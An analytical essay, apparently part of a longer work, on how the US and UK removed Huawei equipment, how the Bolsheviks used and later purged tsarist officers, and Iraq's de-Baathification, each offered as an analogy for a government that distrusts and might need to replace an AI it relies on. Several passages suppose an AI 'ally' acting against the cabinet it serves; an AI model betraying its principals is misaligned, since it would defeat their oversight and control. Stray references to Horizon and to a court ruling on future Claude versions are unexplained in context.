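The United States and the United Kingdom decided in 2020 to remove Huawei's equipment from their telephone networks because they distrusted the Chinese company. Distrust was only one of the reasons to replace Horizon, which was also old and faulty, but Huawei's equipment was modern, cheap and reliable enough for carriers around the world to keep buying it. Although rivals such as Ericsson and Nokia already sold equipment that did the same job, American carriers are still working on the removal more than six years later, and the last British deadline is a year away.

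### Why the equipment was distrusted

A company that supplies equipment for a telephone network keeps sending software updates, and its engineers often help maintain the network. American and British officials feared that the Chinese government could make Huawei use this access to intercept calls or shut a network down. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Huawei said it would not spy for anyone, and neither the American nor the British government published proof that it had done so in their networks.

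Britain first tried inspecting Huawei's products and source code. The work began in 2010 at a centre in Banbury that Huawei paid for and British officials supervised. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in the way Huawei wrote software and said it could offer only limited assurance about the risk. British security officials did not think the Chinese state had planted the defects.

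In January 2020 the British government still believed it could manage the danger by keeping Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the networks and limiting its share of the rest. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to computer chips. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other components, and British officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for its products. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei equipment for 5G, the latest generation of mobile network, from the end of the year, and told companies to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The D.C. Circuit later accepted a similar argument about future versions of Claude.

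### The American programme and its missing money

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 became law on 12 March 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2025), the Act required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, to list equipment that threatened national security and to set up a programme to pay for replacing it. The programme covers equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Most of the carriers that needed the money were small and rural, because the largest American carriers had mostly bought from other suppliers.

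Carriers told the FCC in 2020 that the work might cost about $1.8 billion, and Congress appropriated $1.9 billion that December. After carriers applied, the FCC approved costs of $4.98 billion, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Part of the increase came from Congress opening the programme to larger carriers. The 2020 estimate was also based on a survey taken before most carriers had worked out what each site would need.

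Because of a $3.08 billion funding shortfall, in July 2022 the FCC could offer each smaller carrier only 39.5 per cent of its approved costs. A carrier that replaced only 40 of its 100 masts would have to maintain two sets of equipment, and the other 60 masts would still pose the risk that the law was meant to remove.

The shortfall lasted until a law signed on 23 December 2024 allowed the FCC to borrow the rest of the money, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Anounces Additional Congressional Funding*. The FCC borrowed the full $3.08 billion in March 2025, and in April it raised the smaller carriers' allocations to 100 per cent of their original estimates. In June 2026 it sold rights to use radio frequencies at auction for $3.572 billion and repaid the loan. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* concluded that carriers could now finish without worrying about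 funding, which is true of the smaller ones but not of Level 3, a larger company that the FCC had originally turned down for lack of money. Level 3 has been allocated less than 30 per cent of its approved costs.

### The American deadlines

The FCC gave carriers up to a year after approval to claim their first payment, and the law gave them one year from that payment to finish the work. The carriers approved in July 2022 should therefore all have finished by about July 2024. By October 2023 the FCC (2023) was already granting extensions, including one to WorldCell Solutions, whose first deadline was 24 November 2023. By May 2026 the FCC had extended that deadline to 31 August 2026.

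When full funding arrived, the FCC gave the smaller carriers a new common deadline of 8 May 2026. A week before that date, an FCC order, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), extended the deadline for 27 of them, which had filed 65 of the 126 applications in this part of the programme. The FCC wrote that it expected no further extensions to be necessary. In September, its *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026) gave four of the same carriers more time, two of them until 2027. The next month, the FCC granted extensions to 14 companies, according to *FCC OKs 14 More 'Rip And Replace' Extensions* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

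By 15 June 2026 carriers had certified the work as complete for 53 of the 126 applications, or 42 per cent. The FCC had approved claims worth $1.49 billion by the end of May, about 30 per cent of the costs it had accepted. Carriers claim money as they spend it, so the final cost is still unknown.

The 42 per cent completion rate understates how much of the security risk has gone, because an application counts as complete only when the carrier has removed the old equipment, destroyed it and installed the replacement. Advantage Cellular had removed all of its Chinese equipment and was waiting for three pieces of new equipment. Nemont, a telephone cooperative, had also removed and disposed of all of its Chinese equipment, but it expected installing and testing the replacement to take until November.

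### Replacing a network while people are using it

A mobile network has two main parts. The masts carry the antennas and radios that connect to people's phones. The core consists of central computers that check who each customer is and direct calls and data.

To replace the equipment on a mast, engineers first check that the structure can bear the new load and get permission to work there. They then bring the antennas, radios, cables and power units to the site. Viaero, a carrier based in Colorado, told the FCC that a crew cannot start until every piece has arrived, so one late part can delay several sites. Once the crew has fitted the equipment, engineers drive around the area to measure the signal, adjust the settings and make sure emergency calls get through. If the mast has room for both sets, the old radios can keep working until the new ones pass these tests. Otherwise the carrier has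 to switch the mast off temporarily and rely on neighbouring masts to cover the area.

A fault in the core can cut off every customer, whereas a fault on one mast affects only one district. Engineers therefore usually build the new core beside the old one, move customers across in groups and keep the old core ready in case something fails. Even a small core can take months to finish. Copper Valley Wireless, in Alaska, had replaced the equipment on all its masts by the summer of 2026 but still had to bring into service two gateways, which connect its core to outside data networks. Before it could do so, the organisations that shared the core all had to agree on a scheme of network addresses.

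An operator cannot always run its old and new networks at the same time. Gogo, which provides internet connections to aircraft from masts on the ground, told the FCC that its networks could not operate together, so it has to switch the whole country over at once. First it needs the final version of its new software, which was already many months overdue in April 2026, and then flight tests and approval from the aviation regulator.

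Equipment outside a carrier's own buildings also delays removal. Point Broadband had 1,500 customers with Chinese equipment at their premises, and it could not remove the Huawei routers at its own sites until it had visited them all. These visits can be slow because some customers do not answer the phone or the door.

### Why rural carriers had the most trouble

Copper Valley has to send some of its equipment by barge and then by helicopter, which cannot fly safely in bad weather. Union Telephone has 115 sites on federal, tribal or other public land where it needs permits, which typically take 15 months to get. Some allow work for only three months a year. At Pine Belt Cellular, a migratory bird's nest kept workers off one tower until the autumn.

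Small carriers also compete with much larger buyers. Tower crews are scarce because big carriers want them at the same time, and data centres are buying the same power equipment and memory chips. About 35 per cent of the carriers that sent the FCC an update in the spring of 2026 reported trouble getting equipment, up from 17 per cent in the FCC's previous report to Congress. NfinityLink found that replacement equipment for its core did not support the software it needed, and a new supplier wanted up to a year to deliver. The FCC extended NfinityLink's deadline by only six months, so the company may well need another extension.

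Carriers had a reason to emphasise such obstacles, because the FCC may grant an extension only if the delay was not the carrier's fault. The agency did check their claims, and in March 2026 it refused two requests that lacked detail, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Rejects Rip-And-Replace Extension Requests* (2026). One was from WorldCell, which got its extension a month later after supplying more evidence. Many of the other delays are also easy to confirm from suppliers' emails and permit records.

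The Competitive Carriers Association, which represents many of these companies, warned in February 2026 that rural communities could lose service if the FCC held to the May deadline, Broadband Breakfast (2026) reported. The association was lobbying for more time, but the danger was plausible. A carrier that has to remove its old equipment before the replacement works must switch off part of its network, and in remote places customers may have no other network. Flat Wireless came close to this position. It had already destroyed all its Huawei equipment when the FCC put its payments on hold, and then told the agency it could not make the progress it needed on the new network.

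### The British deadlines

The British government made the telephone companies pay for the removal and gave them about seven and a half years. It expected the decision to cost them up to £2 billion and to delay the spread of 5G by two to three years. In October 2022 it sent legally binding instructions to 35 companies. The instructions kept the 2027 deadline for removing Huawei equipment from 5G networks but moved the deadline for the network core from January 2023 to the end of that year. Companies could keep Huawei equipment in their fibre broadband networks, up to a cap of 35 per cent.

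BT, which owns the mobile network EE, was among the companies most affected. In January 2020 it estimated that the earlier limits on Huawei would cost it £500 million over five years. When the government ordered full removal from 5G in July, BT said the same sum would cover the extra work. This was possible largely because the deadline was long. Mobile companies replace much of their equipment every few years anyway, so BT could choose another supplier when it next did so.

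A shorter deadline would have been much harder to meet. A few days before the July decision, Howard Watson, BT's chief technology officer, told a parliamentary committee that removing Huawei's equipment within three years would cause blackouts for customers. He asked for at least five years and preferably seven. BT stood to benefit from a longer deadline, but the government accepted most of Watson's argument.

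Even so, BT struggled to remove Huawei from its core network. In 2018 it said it was removing Huawei equipment from the core of EE's network and expected this to take about two years. Five years later it missed the extended government deadline. Nearly all its traffic had moved off Huawei's core equipment by then, and what remained was mainly on its older 2G and 3G services. The deadline for removing Huawei from 5G networks is still the end of 2027.

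### How far the two removals overran

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The government | The telephone companies |
| First deadline | About July 2024 at the latest | End of 2027 for 5G |
| Present deadline | March 2027 or later for some smaller carriers, May 2027 for Level 3 | End of 2027 for 5G |
| First cost figure | $1.9 billion appropriated | £500 million estimated by BT for itself |
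| Later cost figure | $4.98 billion approved | BT kept its estimate in July 2020 |

The American programme's approved costs were 2.6 times the first appropriation. The smaller carriers were supposed to take at most two years from July 2022 to remove the equipment, but the slowest will take at least four years and eight months. Both countries will need about seven years from their original decisions, although the United States set far shorter deadlines.

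Lack of money probably caused much of the American delay. The smaller carriers waited 33 months for full funding, from July 2022 to April 2025, and the slowest will finish at least 32 months late. The wait would explain the whole overrun only if the carriers had done nothing in the meantime, but they had part of the money from the start and many used it. Late equipment, missing permits and the shortage of crews must therefore account for some of the delay, and would have slowed a fully funded programme too.

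One could reasonably see both removals as successes. Congress eventually funded the removal it had committed to, and the spectrum auction raised more than the FCC had borrowed. British companies accepted the cost, and BT kept its network running throughout. Both governments persisted when the work proved slow, whereas the Post Office gave up on its first two replacements for Horizon. Both countries were also rich enough to afford a few billion dollars or pounds.

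Both governments could remove the equipment slowly because they were at peace with China and judged that they could tolerate it for a while longer. Huawei's products kept carrying calls for years after officials had declared them a threat, and the company could still have misused any access it had. A cabinet that feared its AI ally might act against it within months could not choose a seven-year removal to keep the cost down. Watson's warning suggests that a much faster removal would have caused blackouts.

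## Former tsarist officers in the Red Army

In 1918 the Bolsheviks gave most of the senior posts in their new army to former tsarist officers. They had seized power in Russia the previous autumn and were fighting a civil war against the Whites, a loose group of armies led largely by other former tsarist officers. Like the cabinet in the scenario, the Bolsheviks expected some of their helpers to betray them and had no time to train better ones. They had largely won the war by the end of 1920 but kept thousands of the old officers for another ten years.

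### Why the Bolsheviks needed them

The Bolsheviks had planned to rely on armed workers and peasants under elected officers instead of a regular army, and they expected revolutions abroad to protect them. In February 1918 their volunteers could not stop a German advance. Lenin had to sign a treaty giving up Finland, Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic states. Peter Whitewood's *The Red Army and the Terror* (2012) describes how Leon Trotsky, who became war commissar that March, then brought back conscription, strict discipline and appointed officers.

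Very few Bolsheviks could plan a campaign or supply an army. About 8,000 former officers volunteered in the first months of 1918, some of them to defend Russia against Germany. That summer the government began conscripting others in its territory. Alexander Kavtaradze, a Soviet historian, counted about 48,000 conscripted by August 1920. The Bolsheviks called these men "military specialists".

At the start of 1919 the Red Army needed at least 55,000 commanders but had fewer than 2,000 newly trained "Red commanders", according to *Commanders in the Red Army*, a page on the hobby site Pygmy Wars that draws on Kavtaradze's research. Former officers made up about three-quarters of all commanders in 1918, 53 per cent in 1919 and 42.5 per cent in 1920. The historian Steven Main, who compiled these yearly figures, warned that they were incomplete. Kavtaradze put the share at just over 30 per cent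 by the end of the war. The Bolsheviks were still conscripting former officers during these years, so the share probably fell because they were promoting new commanders even faster.

### What the officers did

Former officers held the largest share of posts at the top of the army and in its planning staffs. In *The Role of General Staff Specialists in the Red Army's Victory in the Civil War*, the historian Andrei Ganin (2013) counted graduates of the Nicholas Military Academy, which had trained the tsarist army's planners. Kavtaradze counted all former officers, so his percentages are higher. A "front" here is a group of armies.

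| Post, 1918–1922 | Academy graduates | All former officers |
|---|---|---|
| Commander-in-chief | 100% | 100% |
| Chief of staff of a front | 93% | At least 93% |
| Commander of a front | 52% | 85% |
| Chief of staff of an army | 71% | At least 71% |
| Commander of an army | 41% | 82% |
| Commander of a division | 7% | 70% |

Historians differ a little on some of these figures. Whitewood cites a count in which former officers held 16 of 20 front commands, or 80 per cent. The academy's graduates were much more common as chiefs of staff than as commanders, partly because they had trained for planning. Ganin adds that loyalty mattered as much as skill when the Bolsheviks chose senior commanders. In 1920 they put Mikhail Frunze, a party leader with little military training, in charge of the campaign against the last large White army. They surrounded him with experienced staff officers who could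 turn his decisions into detailed plans.

Just under half of the 515 staff specialists listed in September 1919 worked in the rear. They supervised military transport and signals, inspected units and worked out how many people and weapons each unit should have. They also rewrote the tsarist army's regulations for the Red Army and taught in its schools. Some preferred teaching because it meant they didn't have to fight other Russians. One of Frunze's supply chiefs had graduated from the tsarist army's academy for supply officers.

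An experienced officer could make a difference within days. In October 1919 the Whites were close to Petrograd when Trotsky replaced the commander defending it with Dmitri Nadezhny, a former lieutenant general. A week later Trotsky said the timely appointment had played a very important part in saving the city. But the Bolsheviks also outnumbered the Whites there about three to one, and Trotsky had spent that week finding supplies and reinforcements.

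Historians have argued for almost a century over how many of the tsarist army's best-trained officers helped the Bolsheviks. In 1932 A. A. Zaitsov, an exiled White colonel, estimated that about a quarter had. He wanted to rebut the charge that the old General Staff had built the Red Army. Kavtaradze later put the figure at a third, but he included men who had taken shortened wartime courses, whom the exiles had left out. Ganin, in *Nicholas Military Academy Graduates in the Russian Civil War Period 1917–1922*, criticised both for relying on incomplete lists. He traced 2,837 graduates and students individually and found that 1,579 had served in the Red Army at some point. Hundreds had served on more than one side, so he also counted each army an officer joined as a separate term of service. The Red Army accounted for about 40 per cent of these terms.

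The Red Army was badly short of staff specialists. In August 1920 it had one for every 1,215 fighting soldiers, while the White army it faced in the south had one for every 65. Ganin attributes part of the Bolsheviks' success to careful records of where each specialist was and what he could do. The Bolsheviks also gave simple staff work to people trained on short courses, which left the specialists free for harder tasks.

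### How the Bolsheviks managed their distrust

A political commissar, usually a party member, worked beside a specialist and countersigned his orders. The commissar watched for treason while the specialist ran military operations. There were too few commissars in 1918, and many specialists complained that two people could not command one unit. Sergei Kamenev, a former tsarist colonel who became commander-in-chief in 1919, came to believe that a communist and a trained staff officer commanded best together. Ganin agrees that the system mostly worked, because commissars made cautious officers act and ignored the officers' old ranks.

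The Bolsheviks also used the officers' families as hostages, a threat that would not work on an AI. In December 1918 Trotsky ordered that only specialists with families in Soviet territory could hold important posts. If a specialist defected, his relatives faced reprisals. The Cheka, the Bolshevik political police, set up special departments to watch the army.

The Cheka often arrested specialists on weak evidence. In July 1919 it accused Jukums Vatsetis, Kamenev's predecessor as commander-in-chief, of belonging to a White conspiracy, but the case soon collapsed. Ganin argues that such arrests made officers afraid to use their initiative and drove some to defect. The army was so short of skilled people that it sometimes employed suspects who were still under investigation. General Zagyu, an expert on organising supplies behind the front, was one of them. Another general in the same case,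 Yazykov, also got a post and used his freedom to flee to the Whites.

Vatsetis reported that many people regarded the staff officers as a necessary evil, to use for a while and then throw away like a squeezed lemon. Experts who expect to lose their jobs after victory have less reason to work hard for it and more reason to defect.

### The dispute at the 1919 party congress

Trotsky argued that the army could not win without the former tsarist officers and that a few traitors were no reason to reject the rest. He wrote that refusing all of them would be like driving every engineer off the railways because some were saboteurs. Lenin supported him. By the party's Eighth Congress in March 1919, Trotsky could also point to several months in which the army had fought well.

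A group called the Military Opposition challenged him there. Its leader, Vladimir Smirnov, conceded that the specialists were "undoubtedly necessary" but argued that they sympathised more with the Whites. He wanted commissars and local party organisations to have more power over them. Many delegates also resented the return of harsh discipline, especially after the execution of a commissar whose regiment had deserted.

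Grigory Sokolnikov defended Trotsky's policy because Trotsky had left for the front. Sokolnikov admitted that some specialists had betrayed the army but said many others had died at their posts. Most delegates in the closed session on military affairs sided with the opposition. A committee of three Central Committee representatives and two opponents then wrote a compromise that kept the professional officers and central command but promised the commissars more authority. By then neither side was proposing to dismiss the specialists, so the dispute was mainly about who should supervise them.

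Personal rivalry also made it harder to judge how dangerous the specialists were. In 1918 Stalin and his ally Kliment Voroshilov forced out the former tsarist general in charge at Tsaritsyn, a city on the Volga, and complained to Lenin that such men could not be trusted. Whitewood thinks Stalin's suspicion was genuine but that he also used it to weaken Trotsky. At the congress, where Lenin's position was clear, Stalin sided against the Military Opposition.

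### Defections and their effects

In July 1918 Mikhail Muravyov, a former lieutenant colonel who commanded the front on the Volga, turned against the Bolsheviks. He died the next day, but the confusion helped the Bolsheviks' enemies capture Simbirsk. That summer almost all of the old staff academy also went over to the Whites, who used it to train new officers. The Bolsheviks had to open their own academy at the end of the year. In June 1919 Nikolai Vsevolodov, the commander of the Red 9th Army, defected to the Whites in the south while his army was retreating from them.

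Between early August and mid-November 1919, 60 former tsarist officers, known as specialists, deserted to the enemy, as did 373 other officers. Specialists made up about half of all commanders that year, so they seem to have been several times less likely to desert. Whitewood concludes that they may have been more loyal than other commanders. But Ganin found that about one in three academy graduates fled from the Red Army between 1918 and 1920. Both findings can be true because most specialists had been junior officers, while the graduates were a small elite whom the Whites were keen to employ.

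The graduates' loyalty depended partly on who was winning. According to Ganin, the Red Army had 695 of them in October 1918 but only 586 a year later, when the Whites were advancing on Moscow. By October 1920, when the Bolsheviks were close to victory, the number had risen to 768. Many of the newcomers had fought for the Whites. The Cheka wanted to put captured White officers in camps and vet them one by one, but the army recruited many of them.

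The Bolsheviks lost a city, some armies' plans and a school to these betrayals, but they still won the war. They could survive a defection more easily because no single specialist controlled the whole army and they could replace a defector with another officer. The government in the scenario would have no such reserve if it gave all its supply planning to one AI.

### Training successors after the war

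Peace reduced the number of experts the Bolsheviks needed. The army shrank from about 5 million people in 1920 to about 600,000 in early 1923. In August 1920 it listed 407 people with staff training, or about one for every 12,000 members. By March 1923 it listed 698, or about one for every 860.

Some of those 698 came from the new academy, which produced its first class in 1921. Its graduates numbered 99 in August 1922 and 221 in March 1923, when they made up about a third of the list. Former tsarist officers did much of the teaching there and in the ordinary military schools, so the Bolsheviks had people they distrusted training their own replacements. Commissars watched these teachers. *"Loyal in Relation to Soviet Power…"*, a collection of documents published by Kaminsky and Ispovednikov (2017), contains the commissars' assessments of the academy's staff in the mid-1920s.

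Mass cuts to the army also removed many former tsarist officers without a purge. *Documents on the Case of the All-Union Military Officers Organization "Spring" (1930–1931)* (Ganin, 2016) reports that at least 110,000 former officers were living in Soviet territory after the war. By the second half of the 1920s, the army employed a little over 10,000 of them. They made up about a tenth of its permanent personnel, though their share among commanders alone may have been higher. In 1925 the army began to combine the posts of commander and commissar, starting with commanders whose politics it trusted.

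Suspicion of the former tsarist officers was slower to fade. Amnesties had allowed more former Whites to join the Red Army, according to *Army subversion in the Civil War and the 1920s* (2016), and in 1923 the political police reported that White exiles were trying to place agents in command posts. The old staff officers nevertheless kept some senior positions for a long time. In the Volga military district, graduates of the tsarist academy served as chief of staff until the spring of 1938, except for a short break in 1926.

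### The arrests of 1930 and 1931

In 1930 the political police, by then called the OGPU, claimed to have found a nationwide conspiracy of former officers, in a case they called "Spring". They made many arrests in Moscow in August and soon extended them to Kiev and Leningrad. Ganin found that the case covered at least 3,276 people, and reported estimates of 5,000 to 10,000 if related cases are included. Some of these people had already left the army, so these figures do not measure the share of serving specialists the army lost.

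There is no good evidence that the conspiracy existed. Interrogators beat prisoners, kept them awake for days and threatened their relatives. If they did not get the confession they wanted, they made the prisoner write another. One former general wrote "My Repentance", then two additions to it. Ganin read more than seventy volumes of the files and found no incriminating evidence apart from these contradictory confessions. He concluded that the OGPU had invented the whole case.

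The timing of the former officers' removal in 1930 had more to do with politics than with the army. Stalin's government faced shortages of food and fuel, anger over its seizure of peasants' land and property, and fear of a foreign attack. In similar cases, it blamed engineers, scientists and other experts from the old regime. Former officers were easy targets because they could not resist. No defeat or sabotage forced the government to remove them, but by then it had trained so many others that it could more easily do without them.

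### What the removal cost

Nobody has measured how much ability the army lost, but its later progress suggests that the loss was not crippling. In 1927 it had few aircraft and a handful of outdated tanks, according to *Of Horses and Men*, but by 1936 it had some of the world's most modern equipment and coherent ideas about how to use it. Much of the equipment came from new factories, which would have produced tanks even if the old officers had not been imprisoned. Mikhail Tukhachevsky, one of the leading reformers, had been a junior tsarist officer.

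Some of the old officers' knowledge had also lost its value. Erich Wollenberg, a German communist who had served in the Red Army, wrote in 1937 that the tsarist army's backwardness had even helped the Reds while they fought only Whites led by officers from the same army. A war against a modern foreign army would have required new methods, which younger commanders could learn without first unlearning the old ones.

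The arrests probably did more harm to teaching and military thought. Those arrested included Andrei Snesarev, a former head of the academy, and Alexander Svechin, one of the country's most important writers on strategy. The authorities released Svechin in 1932 and gave him military work again, which suggests they still had a use for him. Officers who escaped arrest may also have become more cautious, as their predecessors had in the civil war.

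The Red Army's later defeats are a poor guide to the harm done by the arrests. The army fought no major war between the arrests and Stalin's separate purge of 1937 and 1938, which affected at least 35,000 army leaders, according to Whitewood. When it performed badly against Finland in the winter of 1939, it was suffering from that much larger and more recent loss. Most of the purge's victims were the regime's own commanders, which suggests that the regime's distrust did not depend on where its officers came from.

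### How long the Bolsheviks needed the old officers

The regime could do without most of the old officers in field command within about five years of its victory. The much smaller army needed fewer commanders, and thousands of new ones had experience from the civil war. Replacing the old officers in staff work took longer. In March 1923 the list of staff specialists still included 477 people who had not come from the new academy. If its graduates had continued to join at about 110 a year, roughly the size of the first two classes, they could have filled 477 places by the middle of 1927. They would still have lacked the older men's experience, so a reasonable estimate for replacing the old officers in staff work is seven to ten years after the victory.

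A few of the old officers remained useful for much longer. Boris Shaposhnikov, a former tsarist colonel, still headed the General Staff in 1942. The Bolsheviks removed most of the experts they distrusted, but this took them about a decade after they won the civil war, and they had started training successors during it. By contrast, the American authorities in Iraq in 2003 dismissed the old regime's soldiers and officials before they had replacements ready.

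## The dismissal of Baath Party officials and soldiers in Iraq

In May 2003, about six weeks after Saddam Hussein fell from power, the American-led occupation authorities in Iraq dismissed senior Baath Party members from government jobs and dissolved the army. Within a year they were inviting back some of the people they had dismissed.

### Whom the orders removed

The Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA) governed Iraq until June 2004. Its head was Paul Bremer, an American diplomat, and his defence adviser was Walter Slocombe, a former Pentagon official. Bremer arrived in Baghdad on 12 May 2003 and four days later signed the CPA's Order 1, *De-Ba'athification of Iraqi Society* (2003). The order dismissed everyone in the party's four senior ranks and barred them from public employment. It also required interviews with everyone in the top three layers of management in each ministry, state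 company, university and hospital. Any of these managers who was a full party member had to be removed, even without a senior rank.

A week later Bremer signed Order 2, the Coalition Provisional Authority's *Dissolution of Entities* (2003). It abolished the Defence Ministry, the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and Saddam's militias, and dismissed everyone who worked for them. The order treated officers ranked colonel or above as senior party members unless they could prove otherwise, so they also lost their severance pay and pensions.

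Order 1 dismissed people because of their rank in the party, and Order 2 dismissed people because of who had employed them. Both applied regardless of what a person had done under Saddam or how hard they would be to replace. Many Iraqis had joined the party because promotion in their profession depended on it, so Order 1 removed some people who had never believed in the party's aims.

Estimates of how many people lost their jobs under Order 1 range from about 20,000 to 100,000. The lowest figure reflects the planners' intentions. According to *Occupying Iraq* (Dobbins 2009), a history published by the RAND Corporation, they meant to remove the top 1 per cent of about two million party members. The higher estimates probably include managers without senior party ranks and people dismissed by local officials who applied the order too broadly.

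Order 2 affected far more people. Bremer told Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, that the Defence Ministry alone had about 400,000 employees. In June he said that roughly 230,000 officers and sergeants were out of work, not counting conscripts. Thomas Ricks's *Fiasco* (2006) gives a total of 720,000, but this includes 285,000 people in the Interior Ministry, which Bremer had spared.

Bremer spared one ministry because it ran the police, the customs service and, as he wrote to Rumsfeld, "incredibly, the sewer system". He also kept the ministry in charge of universities and another that ran state-owned factories, although he thought both had been part of Saddam's system and expected to dissolve parts of them later. He therefore considered which functions he needed when deciding which ministries to keep, but not when dismissing the individual managers who kept them working.

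### Why Bremer signed them

The Baath Party had ruled Iraq since 1968. Its government killed tens of thousands of Kurds in the late 1980s and crushed a rising by Shia Muslims, the country's largest religious group, in 1991. Sunni Muslims, about a fifth of the population, had held most senior army posts. Many Kurds and Shia feared that the party would return to power if its members kept their offices and weapons. Bremer wrote that the orders would show Iraqis that "neither Saddam nor his gang is coming back".

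The purge was popular. In a poll released that August, 27 per cent of Iraqis wanted all Baathists removed from office and 67 per cent wanted some removed. Dobbins calls it probably the most popular thing the CPA did, though he concedes that the pollsters may have reached too few Sunnis. Iraqi politicians spent the summer asking Bremer to enforce the purge more strictly. But those who wanted only some Baathists removed might have been just as content with a smaller purge.

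Jay Garner, the retired general whom Bremer replaced, had planned to remove only a couple of senior officials from each ministry. The day before Order 1 was issued, he and the CIA's station chief tried to persuade Bremer to appeal against his instructions, but Bremer refused. The relevant departments in Washington had already reviewed the draft order, and Bremer had asked to issue it himself so that Iraqis would associate his arrival with the end of the party.

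Order 2 received less scrutiny. Slocombe circulated drafts within the Pentagon for two weeks, but the National Security Council, which advises the president, heard about the order only the day before Bremer signed it. Nobody there objected. Frank Miller, who coordinated Iraq policy for the council, later said that most of those present had received no warning.

### What happened to public services

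Iraq's public services were already poor before either order. International sanctions had restricted imports of equipment and spare parts since 1990. When the government fell in April 2003, looters wrecked 17 of the 23 ministry buildings in Baghdad. Many senior officials had fled or stayed at home. The dismissals therefore did not cause everything that failed that summer.

Order 1 made it harder for the ministries to recover. Stephen Browning, an American engineer who was overseeing several of them, warned that the Baathists were "the brains of the government", according to Rajiv Chandrasekaran's *Imperial Life in the Emerald City* (2006). Staff who know which supplier has been paid or which province is short of medicine are harder to replace than a building, since a ministry can borrow another building within weeks. The International Center for Transitional Justice, which advises countries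 on dealing with past abuses, blames the purge for "the collapse of many state functions" in *Lessons of De-Baathification in Iraq*. Britain's official Iraq Inquiry was more measured, concluding in 2016 that the purge had reduced the supply of administrators and added to the number of unemployed and angry people. It also thought that Bremer would have done much less damage by removing only the top three party ranks, because the fourth was the largest and included many ordinary professionals.

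Schools provide the clearest evidence that Order 1 itself did harm, because sanctions and stolen equipment don't explain why teachers were missing from classrooms. Estimates of the number of teachers dismissed range from about 10,000 to 40,000. Chandrasekaran reports that some schools in Sunni areas had only one or two teachers left. Party membership varied from place to place, and so did the losses, so a town could be left without a working school even if only a small percentage of teachers were dismissed nationally.

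The order's effect on hospitals is harder to determine because they had also lost equipment to looters, and years of sanctions had left them short of drugs and machines. Some medical staff supported the purge. Before Order 1, doctors had protested when the Americans chose a senior official of the old Health Ministry to run the ministry, and he resigned after refusing to denounce the Baath Party. The CPA limited the loss of medical skill by letting civilian hospitals hire army doctors who had not held senior party rank.

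The electricity shortage is the weakest evidence against Order 1. Iraq generated about 4,000 megawatts before the war, but averaged no more than 3,300 until September 2003. Bremer blamed old and badly maintained power stations, a fragile transmission network and slow deliveries of gas. Engineers from General Electric, who inspected plants around Baghdad in June, blamed sanctions and the theft of spare parts. Output had improved quickly at first, when staff came back to the Electricity Ministry. If a lack of managers had been the main problem, it would probably have shown then.

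Order 2 may have done more harm to the power supply, because the transmission lines needed guards and the CPA had no large Iraqi force to send. An aerial survey between Baghdad and Basra found 15 pylons down in mid-April and 65 in mid-June. Thieves wanted the copper in the cables, and saboteurs were trying to cut off Baghdad. By late August, 623 pylons were down. Nobody knows how many a recalled army would have saved, and some of its soldiers might have joined the theft.

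Power cuts then made security worse. Factories closed for lack of electricity, and the governor of Karbala, a Shia city, said the men who lost their factory jobs were joining the militia of the cleric Muqtada al-Sadr. Most of these recruits were Shia with no loyalty to Saddam, so part of the violence had little to do with the dismissal of Baathists.

### Whether there was an army left to dissolve

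Bremer and Slocombe have always maintained that Order 2 only recognised that the army had already disbanded. American aircraft had dropped leaflets urging Iraqi soldiers to go home, and most had gone. No unit remained intact, and looters had stripped the barracks of their wiring, plumbing and bricks. Most of the lower ranks were conscripts, many of them Shia who had served under Sunni officers. Slocombe said that to recall them, the Americans would have had to "go into their homes and drag them out". The old army also had far too many senior officers. The CPA counted 11,000 generals, compared with about 300 in an American army of similar size, although its count seems to have included colonels and men who had effectively retired.

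Their critics reply that the Americans could have called the soldiers back. Colonel Paul Hughes, who dealt with the remains of the army for Garner, was in touch with Iraqi officers who had registered 137,000 former soldiers for a $20 emergency payment. John Abizaid, then deputy head of the American command for the region, had also met several Iraqi generals. Hughes and other American officers expected most of the army to return if recalled, and the plans Garner had inherited assumed that much of it would stay in service.

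The 137,000 names amount to about a third of the Defence Ministry's workforce. The army's officers could therefore still find a great many of their men, but the list is not evidence that the men would have obeyed orders, since signing up for $20 did not commit them to serve. A recall would also have alarmed the Kurds and the Shia, and the soldiers would have returned to barracks without roofs or beds.

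Bremer and Slocombe were probably right that no army was ready to keep order in May 2003. But Order 2 cancelled the officers' ranks, ended their careers and left them without a date for their next pay. The CPA could have dismissed the worst commanders, kept paying the rest and called back a few units at a time while it repaired their bases. This would have been slow and politically difficult, but it would have left the CPA more ways to change course.

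At least some of the dismissed soldiers' anger came from losing their income rather than their positions. In his memo to Rumsfeld of 19 May, released with the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA) order, Bremer warned that cutting off the army's employees and pensioners could cause unrest, terrorism and crime, and he recommended paying most of them something. But the CPA had no list of employees until mid-June and spent a month debating whom to pay. Former soldiers protested, and on 18 June American troops shot two people dead at a protest outside the CPA's headquarters. Five days later the CPA announced monthly stipends for career soldiers, except about 6,000 who had held senior party rank. The organised protests stopped at once, and American military intelligence no longer listed former officers as a threat.

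During those weeks insurgents began offering young men $100 to kill an American soldier. No one knows how many former soldiers accepted. Dobbins thinks it likely enough that money worries among career soldiers, most of whom had kept their weapons, increased support for the insurgency. The insurgency also drew on men with other grievances, including Islamists and people who opposed the occupation, so it would probably have existed without Order 2. Some former officers later became commanders in Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq in 2014, but by then they had been through years of war, and many had been held in American prisons.

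### How slowly a new army appeared

Slocombe planned to have one division of 12,000 soldiers trained within a year and three divisions within two years. Even three divisions would have been less than a tenth the size of the Defence Ministry's old workforce. The CPA also wanted the force to defend Iraq's borders and keep out of domestic security. The plan did not suit Iraq because the country was not at peace.

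The training began badly. Paul Eaton, the American general in charge, learned of his assignment on 9 May. He hired a contractor to plan the training, but nobody had arranged for instructors to drill the recruits. He had a staff of only 18, so he borrowed officers from Britain, Australia and, for two weeks, an American division.

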